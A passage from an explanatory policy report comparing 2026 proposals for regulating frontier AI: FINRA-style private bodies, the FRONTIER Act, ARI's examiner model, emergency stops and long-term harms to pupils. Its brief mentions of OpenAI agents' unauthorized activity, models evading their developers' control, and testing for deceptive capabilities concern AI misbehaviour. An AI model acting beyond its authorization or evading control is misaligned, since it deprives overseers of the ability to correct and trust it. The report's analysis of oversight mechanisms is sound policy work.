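This process largely answers the parents' objection, because an elected politician can overrule the Authority. It protects the pupils less well, since a popular government could renew the order every year. If the harm would take choices away from later citizens, the law could require Parliament to approve an override before it takes effect. Then the pension office could not dismiss its last experienced clerks while legislators were still debating.

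### Testing whether anyone is in control

An official record can be long and still not show who could have stopped the decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on control of frontier AI, proposes four things that a credible answer must contain. It addresses its questions to AI companies, investors and governments, so the same test can apply to the Authority and the education secretary.

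| Requirement | What the record might contain in the example |
|---|---|
| A named person who made the decision | The chair for the restriction, and the education secretary for the override |
| A date | 1 March for the restriction, and 1 May for the override, which expires after twelve months |
| A number that others can check | Of 40 decisions that someone challenged last year, the Authority changed nine |
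| A stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation | A drill in which the developer switched off the model in 20 schools within a day |

Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept an honest statement that nobody has used or tested the stop. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because many stops could mean either careful supervision or poor control earlier on. They find the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative. That number would also need context, since officials could raise it by writing careless first drafts.

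The paper's main evidence is a collection of fifty older practices, from football referees to product recalls. These show that people have often found it useful to let someone say no, but the paper does not test whether its four requirements would make AI safer. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. Still, the test takes little effort to apply, and it would expose a regulator that claimed the power to withdraw models but had never checked whether withdrawal worked.

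Naming the officials responsible for decisions can also make them too cautious. The paper compares this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. It proposes judging officials by how they reached a decision rather than by how things turned out. A reviewer would check whether the chair disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, and whether anyone punished the person who gave the warning.

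### Secret evidence

If the study had instead found a way to make the school model help attack a hospital's computers, publishing the details would help attackers. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the evidence secret but publish the fact that a record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Officials would have to give a reason for withholding anything else and say how long they would withhold it.

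Someone outside the regulator still has to read the secret part. A small parliamentary committee with security clearance could read it, and judges could examine the evidence in a closed hearing, with a cleared lawyer arguing for the developer. But governments can delay publication of a committee's findings. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent the prime minister a report on Russia in October 2019, and it was not published until July 2020, after a general election. An AI law could require publication on a fixed date unless a judge agreed to a longer delay.

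A developer's commercial secrets deserve less protection than a method of attack. A company might lose some sales if the public learned how often its model gave pupils wrong answers, but parents need that figure to judge the regulator's decision.

### Emergencies

In a fast-moving attack, a regulator cannot wait three weeks for comments. It may also have to act before it understands what is happening. According to *Who Can Say No?*, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorized activity by their agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

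The paper proposes a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a right to a fast appeal. The time limits could follow Britain's Civil Contingencies Act. Emergency regulations under the Act lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. An AI regulator could be allowed to suspend a model for seven days on reasonable suspicion. It would then have to publish its reasons and persuade a judge to extend the suspension.

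Ministers may also need to overrule a restriction quickly, for example to use a suspended model during an epidemic. The same seven-day limit should apply to them. Otherwise a government could call an ordinary political promise an emergency and avoid the public override.

### Results that take decades

Most of the officials who made the school decision would have left office before its most important results appeared. Reviewing how they made it would help, but a regulator could follow every procedure and still consistently make the wrong decisions.

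The Authority could reveal some of its errors sooner by publishing numerical forecasts. If it made 50 separate forecasts about next year's test results, each giving a 20 percent chance of a serious decline, about ten declines should occur. If 30 occur, the Authority is underestimating harm, and if none occur, it is probably exaggerating it. Bad forecasts would give Parliament an early reason to doubt the Authority's judgment, though good forecasts for next year would not prove that it understood the effects on pupils at twenty-five.

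The law could also schedule reviews of a major decision ten and twenty years later, based on the original evidence and forecasts. The pupils would be adults by then, so a randomly chosen group of them could question the Authority's current leaders and advise Parliament on the Authority's mandate. They could help change the rules for the children then starting school, although they could not punish the officials who had made the decision.

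## How do the bodies proposed for frontier AI in 2026 compare?

American companies, legislators and researchers proposed several regulators for frontier AI in 2026, mostly to prevent catastrophes. The proposals differ mainly on who should run the regulator. Some would have AI companies fund and help govern a private body under a federal supervisor, while others would keep the rules and decisions inside a government department.

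### The model from finance

Much of the debate concerns the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for its member firms, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Most brokers must belong to it to do business, and the industry funds it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can rewrite its rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

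Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. He thinks it suits AI because a private body can write rules quickly and can afford good engineers, who cost roughly $1 million a year each. He says Congress has never given a government agency the same freedom over pay and procedure, though in theory it could.

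In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI regulation, and Google's followed the FINRA model. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a similar standards body. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The plan would create an independent, FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC.

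Google's proposed body would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

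Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026. The administration has since produced the voluntary White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force, neither of which can keep a model off the market.

### Thomas's private regulator

Thomas complains that these plans do not explain who would check compliance, or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding. His own design specifies both. Membership would be compulsory for any American company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models met in July. All of a member's models, including those used only internally, would have to pass safety tests before use.

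The private body's staff would audit developers and impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing. Its federal supervisor would handle large fines and the suspension of models already on sale. A developer could appeal to the private body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a court.

The board is the most important part of the design. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas would likewise give independent governors a majority of two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Governors would serve for more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

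This dual approval makes it hard for companies to fill the independent seats with friends. But on a board with FINRA's numbers, five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate they considered too hostile, so the independent majority would consist of people the industry was willing to accept.

Thomas also expects that members, left alone, would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. The supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a particular topic by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. He expects companies to prefer drafting the rule themselves. He thinks they will support some enforcement, because each rule burdens some developers more than others and every company wants its rivals inspected.

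The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If Americans spent $200 billion a year on AI computing, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $200 million, enough to employ 200 engineers at Thomas's figure of $1 million each. No single developer could threaten much of that income. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate, and the supervisor would approve the budget.

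Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI, the federal center that already tests models, and keep it in the Commerce Department. He accepts that the president would control it, since *Trump v. Slaughter* lets presidents dismiss the heads of such agencies, and he relies on the private board for independence. The board's independence would be limited, however, because the supervisor would have to approve every rule before it took effect. The president could not dismiss the board's governors but could still have the supervisor reject their rules and budget.

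### Problems with the private model

A private regulator can lose its independence from government, as happened in securities regulation. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how a 1934 law let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review private rules, change them and enforce the law directly. The SEC also began to influence the private bodies informally.

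The Cato Institute commentary accepts that some of this was justified, because expelling a broker can end its business. An AI regulator that could block a model would have similar power over a developer. The courts require close government supervision of such decisions, but each added approval and appeal makes the private body slower and more like an ordinary agency. It might therefore lose the speed that Thomas hopes for.

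The commentary proposes several smaller private bodies instead of one. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. The private bodies would develop tests and carry out audits, while a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to block a model. This would use agencies' existing expertise. But developers might try to have their models assessed by the most lenient body, and a harm outside every agency's remit could go unexamined.

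Nguyen and colleagues think a body like FINRA could work, but they list five unsolved problems: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Two of the three previously held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, so they know some of these problems firsthand.

The paper compares industry funding to the fees that bond issuers paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. A majority of public governors helps, but those governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time. The paper therefore proposes that money from outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" means, that companies pay for shared testing equipment, and that institutions with a record of public service run the tests. It does not specify who would provide the outside money, which may be the hardest part.

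An AI regulator would have to handle secrets in a way that FINRA never has. It would quickly discover capabilities that matter to national security, and its access to every unreleased model would make it an obvious target for spies. If intelligence agencies took over, the public would learn little, but if the regulator avoided classified work, dangerous capabilities might go unnoticed. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance which results are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified.

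They would also make each company commit money and access to its models in the same agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either one. Because the science of testing is immature, they would certify a developer's methods and continuous monitoring instead of a single model at a single time. This resembles the approach suggested earlier for models that change faster than a regulator can review them.

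Their point about legitimacy matters most for long-term welfare. They doubt the public would trust a body that tested only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They propose reserving seats for public interest groups and allied governments, and protecting funding for studies of AI's effects on society. Such a body could study the pupils in the example, but it would need another power to act on the results.

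### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the final decisions to the Commerce Department. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bill and introduced it in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists three sponsors from each party.

The bill defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

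Duties increase with a company's size. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million must also publish a safety plan and have an outside auditor check whether they follow it. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must hire an *independent verification organization*, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether the plan is good enough.

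A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers, which would report at least every six months. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But each developer would choose its own verifier, and the bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

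Under the unusual standard that verifiers apply, a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This addresses the complaint that safety regulators ignore the benefits lost through delay. But a model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. Unlike the illustrative clause, the bill has no floor that large benefits cannot override.

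Under the bill, only the Commerce Secretary can stop a model, and only if the danger is imminent. A first order can last up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding based on the current facts. The penalty for breaking an order can be $10 million a day. These orders are the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

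Other violations cost up to $1 million a day. For a company earning $1.7 billion a year, a violation that lasted all year would cost about a fifth of its revenue. For one earning $50 billion, it would cost less than 1 percent, which might be cheaper than complying.

Some supporters also think the power to stop a model comes too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this system of private verifiers, praised the bill but asked for ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

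The bill's definition of a frontier model could also become outdated. The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it. Thomas would let the supervisor replace the threshold with a test of what models can do.

### The November revision

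The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this clause is aimed at frontier-safety laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

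Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier draft, from June, that would have placed oversight in CAISI, given the center $300 million over three years, and ended the auditing rules and the limits on states after three years. The FRONTIER Act introduced in July includes neither that funding nor an expiry date. Its fees cover only the cost of registering developers, so the Under Secretary would depend on Congress for other funding.

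### A stronger government examiner

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the government more of the work. Federal officials would set minimum standards for every developer's safety plan and check whether each plan met them. The standards could become stricter over time but could never reduce the public's margin of safety. They would cover five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and the use of AI to automate AI research.

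At first, the government would do all the examinations. Private verifiers could help later, if enough good ones existed. In a second phase, each developer would also hire a verifier of its choice. In a third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. The government would still do some examinations itself, so it could tell if the verifiers were becoming lenient.

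ARI also tries to stop verifiers from depending on the companies they check. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the verifiers. The rules would cap the share of a verifier's income from any one developer and require verifiers to rotate. Verifiers would lose any early protection from lawsuits once the public relied mainly on them.

Under ARI's plan, officials could halt a model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could request a hearing on the Commerce Secretary's emergency order, but the Secretary's own department would hold it, and no court could normally review the first order during its 45 days. The difference would matter if a Secretary invented a danger to punish a company that had criticized the president.

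The disadvantage of the shorter limit is that evidence can take months to understand, as OpenAI found with its agents' unauthorized activity. It helps that ARI would keep an order in force while the court considered it, but to win, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

The whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would review each part first. This gives Congress a chance to correct mistakes, but opponents could end the system by blocking a vote. A child who started school at six as the system began would be fifteen when it expired, ten years before anyone could test her reasoning at twenty-five. Letting only the strongest powers expire, as suggested earlier, would reduce this problem.

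### Comparing the designs

The table compares Thomas's private regulator, the network of smaller bodies in the Cato commentary, the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and ARI's blueprint.

| Feature | Thomas | Cato Institute | FRONTIER Act | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Prevent catastrophic AI risk | Control cyber, biological and other specific risks | Oversee frontier AI, mainly to reduce catastrophic risk | Reduce risks to public safety and national security |
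| Time horizon | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Power to stop a model | Models must pass tests before use, and the supervisor can suspend them later | A federal agency makes or promptly reviews the decision | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Senior officials, for 72 hours unless they go to court |
| Who appoints and removes its leaders | Developers elect some governors, both groups approve the others, and only the board removes them | Elected politicians or their appointees choose key officials if a body has coercive powers | The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary | Not specified |
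| Who pays | Computing providers, through a levy | Not specified | Congress, with a small registration fee, while developers pay verifiers | Dedicated funding from an unnamed source, while developers pay verifiers through a public fund |
| Who reviews it | The supervisor and the courts | Federal agencies and the courts | Congress, its auditor and the courts | Congress's auditor and the courts |
| When it lapses | No date | No date | No date | After nine years, unless Congress renews it |

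Thomas's design gives the body the most power to keep a dangerous model off the market, because the developer has to show that the model is safe before using it. But safe models would have to wait too, and cautious officials might delay them too long.

His board is also the hardest for a president to control, and his levy is the hardest for companies or Congress to cut off. This independence would leave the public with less control, because voters could not remove the governors, even indirectly, and developers would have a say in choosing all of them.

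ARI's plan has the best defenses against capture, since companies could neither write the standards nor pay their verifiers directly. But it depends on the government hiring and keeping enough experts. ARI suggests using the special pay rules of a national laboratory, which would help, though Thomas doubts Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million.

The FRONTIER Act does the most to make officials explain their decisions to stop a model. The Secretary must put the reasons for a final order in writing, state what would end it, and send it to Congress within three days. Congress also receives a report on these powers twice a year and an annual study of whether the verifiers are independent. But the officials themselves lack independence, because the Under Secretary has no fixed term and the Secretary can ignore the Under Secretary's advice on emergency orders.

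Congress could combine the best features of these plans. For example, a computing levy could pay for ARI's government examiners, and the FRONTIER Act's rules on written reasons could apply to any order the examiners recommended. The private board would be harder to combine with the others because its independence comes from being outside the government.

### Would any of them protect the pupils?

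None of these four designs names long-term welfare or future generations as its purpose, and neither does the commission that Cass Sunstein proposed. This matters because a body's purpose determines what its examiners look for.

If the AI model in the earlier example gradually weakened the reasoning of 10 million pupils, the harm would not count as a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, however large it was, because it would not result from a single incident and a lost skill is not property. The developer would have to publish the model's intended uses and the results of its tests for catastrophic risk, but would not have to report on how pupils learn.

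The bill wouldn't cover the pension office that replaced its clerks either. In the bill, "evading control" refers to a model that escapes the control of its developer or user, whereas the pension model does what its users ask and they gradually forget how to manage without it. If the office belonged to the federal government, the bill's exclusion of lawful federal activity would probably exclude the case anyway.

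ARI's regulator could add areas of risk to the original five. It might add the loss of essential skills, but it would have to show a direct connection to public safety or national security. That seems possible if the staff of a pension office lose the skills to run it, but harder if pupils reason somewhat less well.

Another part of ARI's plan would require companies that use AI to do AI research to report how much of the AI's work humans check, whether those humans have time to check it properly, and whether they ever intervene. The same reports from the pension office would help show whether officials still make the decisions, which drills without AI cannot show.

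In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Human rights are a broader starting point than catastrophes, since they also cover issues such as privacy and discrimination. A single regulator could also deal with harms that span the remits of Britain's existing regulators. But people not yet born cannot go to court, so the law would still need to mention later generations explicitly.

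The simplest change to the American proposals would be to add a duty to study slow harms. Verifiers and examiners would already have access to developers' records, so a law could also let them estimate from usage logs how much schoolwork pupils hand over to a model. These estimates would give Congress the evidence it needs to decide later how much lost learning is acceptable.

### What the companies want

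Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to design a regulator that they would all have to obey. Under Google's plan, the industry would fund the body that tests its models. OpenAI's plan would build on CAISI, which already tests OpenAI's models under a voluntary arrangement. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which Thomas notes has traditionally promoted industry. Anthropic's plan would define a frontier developer partly by its finances, so which of Anthropic's competitors had to comply would depend partly on where the financial thresholds were set.

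These interests do not make the proposals wrong. Companies also benefit from clear rules, especially after the government made Anthropic disable two models in June and then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A law with published tests and a right of appeal would protect developers from such treatment, and customers from losing a product without explanation.

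Letting companies decide who has to comply would be more worrying. Established developers could set the threshold low enough to burden new competitors, or high enough to exempt their own smaller models. Thomas would therefore leave this decision to the supervisor.

Companies also want to avoid 50 different sets of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members are technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. A single standard would still reduce paperwork, but the estimate is weak evidence of how much the country would gain.

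### Prospects in the new Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said Congress might combine it with related bills for a December vote. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both houses. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They will still need some Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome opposition. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each house, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Republican votes would be harder to win for a bill that Obernolte no longer supported.

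Democrats also have to decide which committees will write the law. The June draft covered so many subjects that it was split into 11 bills for as many as eight committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they want to keep their authority. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

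Disclosure and outside audits probably have the best chance of passing. At the event Saxena covered, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported these measures. A purpose that covered later generations would be harder to pass. Obernolte's stated aims are protection from catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and American leadership in AI, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

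The main dispute is still how far Congress should limit the states. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze on state laws, like the one in the June draft. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to pass a national law that matched the strongest state protections.

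This dispute may matter less for the pupils than it seems. Even the stricter July version of the FRONTIER Act would let states protect children from harm caused by using AI and decide which AI systems their governments buy. A state could therefore test pupils without AI every year and refuse to buy the model for its public schools until it had seen the results.
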